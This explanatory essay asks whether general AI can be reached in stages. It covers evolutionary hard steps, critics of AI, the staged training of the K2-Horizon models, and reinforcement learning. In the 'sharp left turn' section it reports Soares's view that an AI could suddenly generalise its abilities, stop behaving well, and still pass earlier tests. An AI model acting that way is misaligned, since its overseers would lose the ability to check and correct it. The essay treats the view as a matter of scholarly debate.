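| 5.7, from later studies of the Earth's future | 0 | 4 |
| 5.7 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |

Under the model, a long series of lucky steps is also very unlikely. If humans appeared four fifths of the way through the habitable period, the chance that the last of *n* hard steps would come that early is about 0.8ⁿ. This is 21 per cent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred.

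The most recent part of the route is also unlikely to contain several hard steps. If there were five in all, ending with humans, the chance that any of the other four fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would be only about half a per cent. But the model allows one hard step in that period. Shulman concludes that a machine as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning of human-level AI, because nobody would know whether the remaining step was hard.

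### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps, meaning very unlikely ones. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it unlikely.

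Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why some evolutionary steps seem to have happened only once. Other cases may be missing from the fossil record. Within the last 140 million years, for example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned captured bacteria into organs of photosynthesis, much as the ancestors of plants and algae had done. Biologists had long thought this happened only once. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably have no evidence of them. The first organisms to succeed at a step can also prevent others from repeating it, by occupying the available space or changing the environment.

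Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because the Earth itself changed slowly. People need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. They present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

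Oxygen accounts for most of the delay but not for the last 400 million years. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, but he still considers the human combination of traits an unlikely step. Astronomers may be able to test the wider dispute. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, atmospheres like ours should be extremely rare on other planets. Mills and colleagues' alternative implies that they should be common on planets where life has had enough time.

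Much of this dispute is irrelevant to AGI, because an engineer doesn't have to invent the complex cell or wait for breathable air. The relevant question is how hard it was for evolution to get from simple nervous systems to animal intelligence, and from there to human intelligence. Convergent evolution suggests that the first step was not especially hard, but there is much less evidence about the second.

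### Apes, humans and the "sharp left turn"

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks the last part of the route to human intelligence was abrupt and that AI will go through something similar. In a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he points out that natural selection never trained people to build rockets, yet they reached the Moon. Humans with their machines suddenly surpassed every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight.

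Soares expects an AI to reach a similar point, which he calls the sharp left turn, where it begins to work well in fields far from its training. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that has learned enough of them moves towards general competence. It doesn't have to redesign itself to do this, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning themselves. He also expects the AI to stop behaving well at that point. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but once humans could reason about leaving descendants, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception.

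If Soares is right, a system could pass every test in the early stages and its builder would still learn little about the last one. But his measures of human success reflect what civilizations have built. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time nobody could fly. Airspeed rose in the last few generations with no comparable change in the brain.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the jump by culture. Evolution changes the genome once a generation. A brain that adjusted itself once a second would make nearly 800 million adjustments in 25 years, but most of what it learned would be lost when the person died. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each generation could start from the last one's knowledge. Pope regards this as the removal of one enormous inefficiency, which AI training doesn't have because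 the network keeps what it learns at each step. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left* points out that he claims only that human history supports neither side, not that it supports gradual progress.

Culture fits the dates better than a sudden change in the brain, but it leaves some of the jump unexplained. Many animals pass information to their young by example, and chimpanzees have local traditions of tool use, so something else must explain why human culture built on itself and theirs did not. Pope may also be too confident that AI has no similar inefficiency left. Language models still lose what they learn in a session. If developers found a good way to combine what millions of copies learn at work, the models' abilities might rise quickly, for much the same reason Pope gives for humans.

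Studies of brains suggest that the physical change was modest. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain that size. A chimpanzee has about a third as many, and fossil skulls show that the enlargement took millions of years. But size alone doesn't produce human intelligence. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for controlling movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

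Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others and understanding what they meant. Pope's explanation would predict this result if the crucial change was a greater capacity to learn from other people.

Brain scaling therefore supports a short last step in construction, with no obvious new organ, but it doesn't show whether ability rose smoothly. A small enlargement might have made an important skill reliable for the first time. *Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests another way a jump could have been hidden. An easily improved part of the brain might have evolved alongside a crude substitute for some difficult component, until the real component appeared by great luck and replaced the substitute.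 Counting neurons couldn't detect such a change in wiring, but nobody has identified the component.

### What does training correspond to?

One reader of Soares's post asked whether raising a child also counts as an example of developing intelligence. If it does, training a network might resemble a child's development more than evolution, and the jump from apes to humans would be the wrong precedent.

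Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, took this view in his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the program that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution by designing a good learning method themselves. He thought an automatic search for such a method would take too much computation, because every candidate has to learn for a long time before anyone can judge it.

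The objection that the search would need too much computing is strong for human-like learners. Cotra estimated that a human lifetime of about 30 years takes 10²⁴ operations. A million such lifetimes would take 10³⁰, or 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The objection is weaker for learners with short childhoods in simple worlds, where the search proposed by Dupoux and colleagues would probably have to begin.

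Byrnes's comparison also leaves out that ordinary training can create a new way of learning, as evolution did, while filling the network with knowledge, as learning over a lifetime does. For example, gradient descent produced the induction heads that let a language model learn from its context, without an engineer designing them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn as animals do, from the results of their own actions. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence, since language is a thin layer on top. Convergent evolution gives this view some support. So does the short time since our line separated from the chimpanzees', because those 6 million years are only about 1 per cent of the history of nervous systems.

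However, the time evolution took to produce an ability is poor evidence of how hard the step was, because a hard step that succeeds can be quick, as Hanson's locks illustrate. The thin layer also makes a very large difference, since no squirrel has developed a cumulative culture. Language models have learned mathematics and programming without first mastering what a squirrel can do. A squirrel's abilities may still be the harder part of matching people in the physical world, but some kinds of abstract thought evidently don't require mastering them first.

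Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton later that year that today's developers are making ghosts rather than animals. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. Language models get their preparation by imitating human-written text, which Karpathy called a crude but practical substitute for evolution. He acknowledged that later training might make the ghosts more like animals.

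His contrast describes current models better than either simple analogy, but pretraining, the substitute for evolution, differs from it in what it passes on and what it starts from. The genomic bottleneck forces evolution to pass on compact instructions for building a brain, whereas pretraining passes on all the weights, including a vast number of facts and habits that a genome doesn't encode. Pretraining also starts from the written products of general intelligence, which evolution never had. This huge shortcut may explain why models have come so far with so little computation by evolutionary standards. But no species has taken this route, so our own existence can't guarantee that it leads to general intelligence.

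## Could general intelligence be impossible to reach in pieces?

Since the 1960s, critics of AI have argued that partial successes will not add up to general intelligence. Depending on which of their arguments, if any, are correct, a generally intelligent machine might be impossible to build, or possible to build but not by designing its parts one at a time. A half-built machine might also look no better than a failed project even if it were well on the way to completion.

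### The first step

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", which Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, described as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She noted that people had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger.

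Early success is weak evidence that a method will keep improving, because a method that will later stall can at first improve almost as fast as one that won't. Suppose one method gains a point for every unit of work until it reaches 100. Another can never pass 40, and its score after *n* units is 40(1 − e^(−n/40)). After four units of work the scores are 4 and 3.8. After 40 units they are 40 and 25, and after 100 they are 100 and 37.

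However, pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that the path stops. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a 1968 reply to an earlier critique, MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of the opposite mistake. He said Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would.

Climbing trees may well have been a step towards reaching the Moon. Many biologists think that grasping hands and forward-facing eyes evolved for life in trees, and our ancestors later used both to make tools. But nobody could have known that at the time, and the monkey's height above the ground did not show how much progress was still needed.

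Connections between the steps of a path would be better evidence that it continues. One test is whether later abilities use earlier ones. Kapl and colleagues' grown language model passes this test in a small way, because most of its strongest induction heads descended from earlier ones. Another test is whether developers can predict what the next model will be able to do, including on tasks they did not prepare it for.

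The most persuasive test of a method is an obstacle that critics chose, because its developers could not have picked it to suit themselves. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense, and Mitchell agrees that it is a barrier. Even a method that overcame it might meet another obstacle later.

### Components that need one another

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, ask why researchers can't agree on a test for being halfway to human-level AGI. They list several candidates, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning any video game by playing it. For each test, some researchers think it captures the central problem, while others expect a narrow system built for that one task to pass it without being a step towards general intelligence.

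Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that the cause may lie in intelligence itself. Goertzel uses the term cognitive synergy for abilities that work well only when several components support one another. In a simplified example, a system with all ten of the components it needs would match a person, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly do anything.

Their full hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", adds that for any given task, some much simpler program will beat the unfinished system. They think this is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to make than one that works alone. That was their experience with OpenCog, a system that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. If they are right, narrow programs will outperform unfinished general ones on every intermediate test.

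Suppose a system has five components, each with a level between 0 and 1, and its overall ability is the product of the five levels.

| Levels of the five components | Average level | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| All at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Raising one component from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.006 to the overall ability if the others are at 0.5, but 0.066 if they are at 0.9. This is the two-weight model with more factors, so a trainer who rewarded only the product should expect a long plateau. Scoring each component separately, if possible, would avoid most of it.

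In the same calculation, either of those improvements increases overall ability by a fifth. A builder can detect that gain by comparing the system with its earlier version over enough trials, even if the system still loses to a narrow program. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument is strong against comparisons with narrow programs but much weaker against comparisons with an earlier version. Comparing versions fails only if the missing component is at exactly zero, because improving the others then changes nothing.

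It is uncertain whether real abilities multiply in this way, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. Some evidence from brain injuries supports the idea. A neuropsychologist who commented on Goertzel and Wigmore's post explained that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, because those areas have to work together. Planning depends on so many processes that when a patient fails at it, the examiner can't tell from that failure alone which process is damaged.

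Evidence from brain surgery counts against Goertzel and Wigmore's claim that two thirds of an AGI may be of little use, just as two thirds of a human brain may be. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum in children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. Their brains had time to reorganize, and losing a small but vital part, such as the brainstem, would have killed them, but these cases suggest that general intelligence can survive the loss of much of the brain.

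GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so it would have no overall ability if overall ability were the product of the domain scores. Yet many people found it useful. Multiplying the scores may be a good way to judge whether a system is *general* but a poor way to measure how much it can do.

It also fits some tasks better than others. Answering a history question may need only one or two components, while a month of office work needs planning, memory, judgement and the ability to notice mistakes. Researchers could test this by damaging the components of a finished system one at a time and in pairs. Suppose damaging either of two components halves the score on some task. Damaging both should then leave a quarter of the score if the effects multiply, and nothing if the losses add up.

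Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing and would welcome a good test of partial progress. They advise builders not to worry much about getting impressive results along the way. This advice is risky because a project with nine good components and one missing, and a project whose whole design is wrong, would both have little to show, and the people running the second could use the advice to excuse their lack of results.

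In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore proposed judging a system by its history. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it had learned its skills step by step. Goertzel objected that a programmer could build in the finished skill and make it appear gradually. That would be hard to do with a network whose training records others can inspect, so a record of how each skill developed is still useful evidence.

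### Behaviour that nobody can derive from the parts

Loosemore had his own, more fundamental objection to building intelligence from designed parts, which he called the complex systems problem. He set it out in messages to an AI mailing list, collected in Loosemore (2006), *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. He considered systems of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt to one another. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some freeze. A few show orderly large-scale behaviour that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the units.

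Loosemore's example is Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce the glider, a pattern of five cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Loosemore doubts that anyone will ever find equations for deriving all such patterns from the rules.

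Loosemore thinks AI designers ignore this problem. They want the whole system to reason well, for instance by the rules of probability, so they give its parts the same kind of rules and assume the whole will reason well too. Such a design may work when a programmer supplies a few tidy pieces of knowledge, then gradually stop working once it has to acquire its own knowledge from the world. He compares this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit until the area gets large.

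He wrote, "Am I trying to say that an AGI cannot be built at all? NO!" He wanted researchers to experiment by building many complete systems with different local rules and measuring what each one does. In another exchange on the list, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, he challenged his opponents to name anyone who had done this, and said nobody had.

Modern training largely answers him. Gradient descent sets a language model's weights by the error of the whole network, so nobody has to work out each weight on paper, and developers try out different designs and settings on small models before they train a large one. The Game of Life has a similar history. Enthusiasts found gliders by running the game, since they could not derive them from the rules, and later used them as signals in working computers they built inside it.

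Experience with neural networks also supports part of his warning. Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant learned to walk and then lost the ability, even though the learning rule seemed sound. The researchers found both the problem and a remedy by running the system for a long time. A method that works through the early stages can therefore fail later for reasons that are hard to foresee.

In his comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Loosemore also described a limit of trial and error. It works when a small change in the mechanism can produce a small improvement in behaviour. He expects builders to reach many points where no small change helps, because the nearest better system has a very different mechanism, and to get stuck there without knowing why. Learning parity is a proven example of this problem for gradient descent. He proposes staying close to the design of the human mind, because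 he thinks evolution has already found a region where small changes help. Language models have improved greatly without following this advice, so at least one other such region seems to exist, though it may not extend as far as general intelligence.

Loosemore's argument also implies that nobody can give an absolute guarantee that a system will be friendly if they can't derive its behaviour from its parts. Developers can still measure how it behaves in the situations they test.

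### A brain that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, start from similar ideas about complex systems and reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and that even a machine with the general cognition of a crow is. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
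2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can build an AGI.

They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but claim that the mathematics needed to apply those laws to it is out of reach. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say that overcoming the obstacle would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come.

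William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, answered Landgrebe and Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He says "cannot" can mean either that nobody currently knows a method or that no method can exist. Turing's halting problem is an example of the second. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second kind of impossibility, but according to Rapaport they give evidence only for the first, and he adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

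Rapaport's more important reply is that nobody has shown that AGI needs a perfect model. Self-driving cars don't have to be perfectly safe to be safer than human drivers. People also have to act on incomplete knowledge of a complex world, since anyone who tried to take everything into account would be unable to act. An AGI has to fall within the range of human ability, which doesn't require copying any particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines as complex systems, and engineers build them without being able to model them completely.

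This may be slightly unfair to Landgrebe and Smith. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon reads them as requiring less, taking an "adequate" model to be one whose predictions are reliable enough for the situation in which someone needs it. But the argument is no stronger on this reading. If "adequate" means perfect, the fourth premise is believable, but the third requires more than an AGI needs. If it means reliable enough, the third premise is reasonable, but the fourth becomes an empirical claim about how good models can get.

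Landgrebe and Smith argue that approximate models are not enough, because their predictions drift away from reality exponentially. If an error of 0.1 per cent doubles every minute, it passes 100 per cent after ten minutes. This rules out long forecasts, but a driver can watch the road and correct course along the way. If a system checks its surroundings every two minutes and brings the error back to 0.1 per cent, the error never gets above 0.4 per cent. Intelligent action depends much more on such correction than on long prediction.

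### The argument from changing conditions

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate the argument with more emphasis on learning. They argue mainly that intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if its long-run average in a single case equals its average across many cases. They illustrate the difference with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability.

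Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that training lowers the loss on past examples. A low loss implies good results on future examples only if those examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. They argue that in human affairs future examples never do, so no amount of past data is an adequate sample.

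Landgrebe and Smith also respond to two standard arguments for AGI. The first is that mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that capacity is not the obstacle, but point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed function to be learned. The second comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that this is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles.

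These are fair objections to the claim that the two results prove AGI is achievable, but they don't show that it is impossible. Building a new mind doesn't require the starting state of an existing one, just as simulating a realistic storm doesn't require reproducing a particular past one.

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can have a simple and useful model. With school algebra, a player can work out that staking only a quarter of his wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 if he wins and 0.9 if he loses, so a win and a loss together leave him 1.25 per cent richer. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple case doesn't apply to real complex systems. That may be true, but then their argument depends on complexity, and non-ergodicity alone is not enough to support it.

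A system can also succeed without a guarantee. People have no guarantee that the future will fit their experience, yet they often cope. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation. But on their own view the brain is a physical system, and evolution produced it without using a mathematical model. They would have to explain why mutation and selection could find such a system but no search by engineers ever will.

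Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests made of constantly renewed material, because machines can't cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training. Taken literally, the claim about unseen sequences is false, since induction heads can complete pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, but they would need to specify how before anyone could test the prediction. They also concede that the flaws they discuss in existing tests weaken the case for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

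### Is learning to be human-like too hard to compute?

A problem is computationally intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

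The proof concerns a problem that they call AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's behaviour in situation *s*, *B_s* is the set of behaviours suitable there, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program must beat that by a small margin *ε*. This requirement is modest, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be very powerful.

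They then connect this to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives examples with yes-or-no labels and must tell which of two cases is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. A machine that could learn from any examples would solve this easily. It would produce a program from the examples, and if that program beat chance on new ones, the first case must be true. So if the problem is intractable, no such machine can work in a practical amount of time.

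Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies the weak point in the proof. The proof needs a machine that can learn from *any* examples a computer can efficiently generate, but building an AGI requires only one that can learn from examples of human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's sentences mostly follow grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules of chess. Noisy parities are probably too hard for any fast method to learn, but that doesn't mean recognizing cats is too hard. In the same way, showing that some patterns are too hard to learn doesn't show that human behaviour is.

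Guerzhoy illustrates the point by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so the same argument would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done well for years. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One idea is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. But people can do little of this in their heads, and when they use pen and paper, the written steps can become training data that makes learning far easier, as they do for parity. A proof would also have to cover every learning method, including those whose built-in assumptions suit the task, as the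 design of convolutional networks suits images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a practical amount of time, then either its appearance on Earth was almost impossibly lucky or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. The observation selection effect weakens this argument, but luck in our ancestry can't explain why nearly every child learns a language. Any difficulty must therefore lie in finding the starting state that children inherit.

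### Possibility, method and measurement

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument and van Rooij and colleagues' proof would rule out AGI if correct, and neither conclusively shows that AGI is impossible. If nobody can obtain a model of human intelligence, or learn one in a practical amount of time, then building AGI would fail whether the machine was trained all at once or in stages.

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by their main objection: that the task is beyond any computer, that it would take too long, that feasible amounts of data can't teach it, that the network lacks the capacity, or that language isn't a matter of computation at all. He finds that a surprising number rest on the objection about data. The latest version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument seems to rest on it too, since they accept that networks have the capacity but deny that anyone can obtain the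 right model. This is a serious doubt, but experiments can provide evidence about it, which they can't do for a claim of mathematical impossibility.

Loosemore's argument favours training complete systems and measuring the results at every stage over designing the parts on paper and expecting them to work together. Dreyfus's argument and Goertzel and Wigmore's concern only what people can infer from an unfinished system. Dreyfus warns against too much confidence after early successes, while Goertzel and Wigmore warn against giving up after early disappointments.

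To rule out staged construction in particular, a critic would have to identify an ability that AGI needs and show that it has no useful partial form and no intermediate steps that any learning method could use. These critics most emphasize common sense and conversation, which children acquire gradually.

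## How far have today's models come by staged construction?

Developers already build leading language models in stages, so these models are the largest test of staged construction so far. Most developers keep their methods secret, but the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi is an exception. In September 2026 it released six models called K2-Horizon. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the release included the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. It rivals other strong open models but is weaker in expert-level science.

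### The making of one model

The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes how the team trained the largest model:

| Stage | Material | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing | Most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language |
| Mid-training | About 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of AI agents at work | Preparation for reasoning and coding, and a text window that grows from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens |
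| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in five fields, with a program that scores each result | Five specialists: search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions or admitting ignorance |
| Merging | The weights of the five specialists | One model with most of each specialist's gains |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 330 billion tokens of demonstrations | Repairs to weaknesses that testing found in the merged model |

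The specialists all started as copies of the mid-trained model and trained separately, so learning one field couldn't damage another. The simplest way to merge such copies, which the team used for its smallest model, is to add up what each one changed. If *w*₀ stands for the shared starting weights and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the specialists, the merged weights are

w = w₀ + c₁(w₁ − w₀) + c₂(w₂ − w₀) + …

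where the numbers *c* set how much of each change to keep. In a nonlinear network this could easily fail. Suppose a model's output is *ab* and both weights start at 1. One specialist raises *a* to 2 and another raises *b* to 2, so each adds 1 to the output. The merged model has both weights at 2 and an output of 4, a gain of 3 instead of 2. But if each specialist changes its weight by only 0.01, the merged gain is 0.0201, almost exactly the sum of the two. Merging therefore works best when the changes are small or affect different parts of the network.

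When the loss jumped during pretraining, the team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it had to go further back. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Six restarted runs got as far as step 199,538, and five of them failed there again, while a run that started 3,500 steps earlier got past it. More jumps soon followed, and the team had to go back once more. Whether a model gets through a stretch of training can thus depend on the checkpoint it starts from.

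The later stages also affected one another, most visibly in the smaller models. A coding specialist was better when it started from a model already trained on mathematics. In the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made its answers much less varied, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Training on long agent tasks made two other models prone to repeating themselves, so the team added a short stage to correct this.

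Developers have not settled on one order for the training stages. Lambert and Timbers describe several recipes in *Conversation 1*. *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses demonstrations first, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, alternates between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* describes a newer approach that trains specialist teacher models in parallel, then trains a single student model on its own answers with guidance from all the teachers.

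Developers make the final additions without changing the weights. They surround the finished model with software, called a harness, that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes. The harness can make up for something the network does badly, such as exact arithmetic or remembering last week's work, but the model has to be able to use it. K2-Horizon's last stage was meant to repair weaknesses that included difficulty with unfamiliar harnesses.

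### What one generation passes to the next

Each training stage starts from the weights of the previous stage, but a new generation of models often starts again from random weights. K2-Horizon started from random weights even though the same team had already built K2-V2. The team reused K2-V2's training software and its method of watching for jumps in the loss. For three of the smaller models, the team also copied the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

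Models inherit more from earlier models through training data. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic, which mostly means that earlier models wrote or rewrote them. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further, using a model that has completed its last training stage to help with its successor's first stage, pretraining. The paper objects that developers now add safety, factual accuracy and reasoning late, when earlier training has already strongly shaped the model.

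Earlier models also help build later ones. METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff used the models mainly as assistants.

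Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, though, success at one stage shortens the work on the next, an effect that Turing's plan for a child machine did not include.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

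Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strong position that no later training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire during pretraining.

The main evidence for this view comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

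1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, its chance rises to 90 per cent on 80 of them and falls to zero on the other 20.

| Tries per problem | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72 |
| 8 | 34 | 80 |
| 64 | 96 | 80 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is much better than the original on the first try, but the original solves more problems when each gets 64 tries. Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the explanation that reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers to those that already tended to succeed.

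*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model's single most likely answer to each problem was wrong. But when the researchers sampled its answers at random, 23.5 per cent were right, and it solved every problem at least once in 64 tries. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the largest gains came from choosing better among strategies already in the pretraining data, and saw no new strategies appear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain without reinforcement learning.

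These findings are convincing for the models and problems tested, but "already able" is a generous description of a model that succeeds once in 64 tries, and it becomes less accurate as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 tries, so 64 tries would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the long task 36 per cent of the time. The model can now do a task it almost never completed before, although it has learned no new kind of step.

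*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving simple skills until the model can chain them together. In the most direct experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then enabled it to carry out longer chains than any it had practised, while training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not. The operations were artificial, but the later stage taught the model to combine earlier skills, as staged construction requires.

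According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), most researchers now think the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. It makes a model more reliable at tasks the model can already do, and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. Far beyond that edge, there is little or nothing to reward. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries and gets 16 tries has only a 1.6 per cent chance of earning any reward. An earlier stage of training therefore has to get the model to succeed at least occasionally.

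Foundations other than pretraining are possible. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go from random weights by playing against itself. It had something to learn from at the start because the rules settle the result of every game and even random play produces some wins. In contrast, a proof or program that is almost right may receive no reward.

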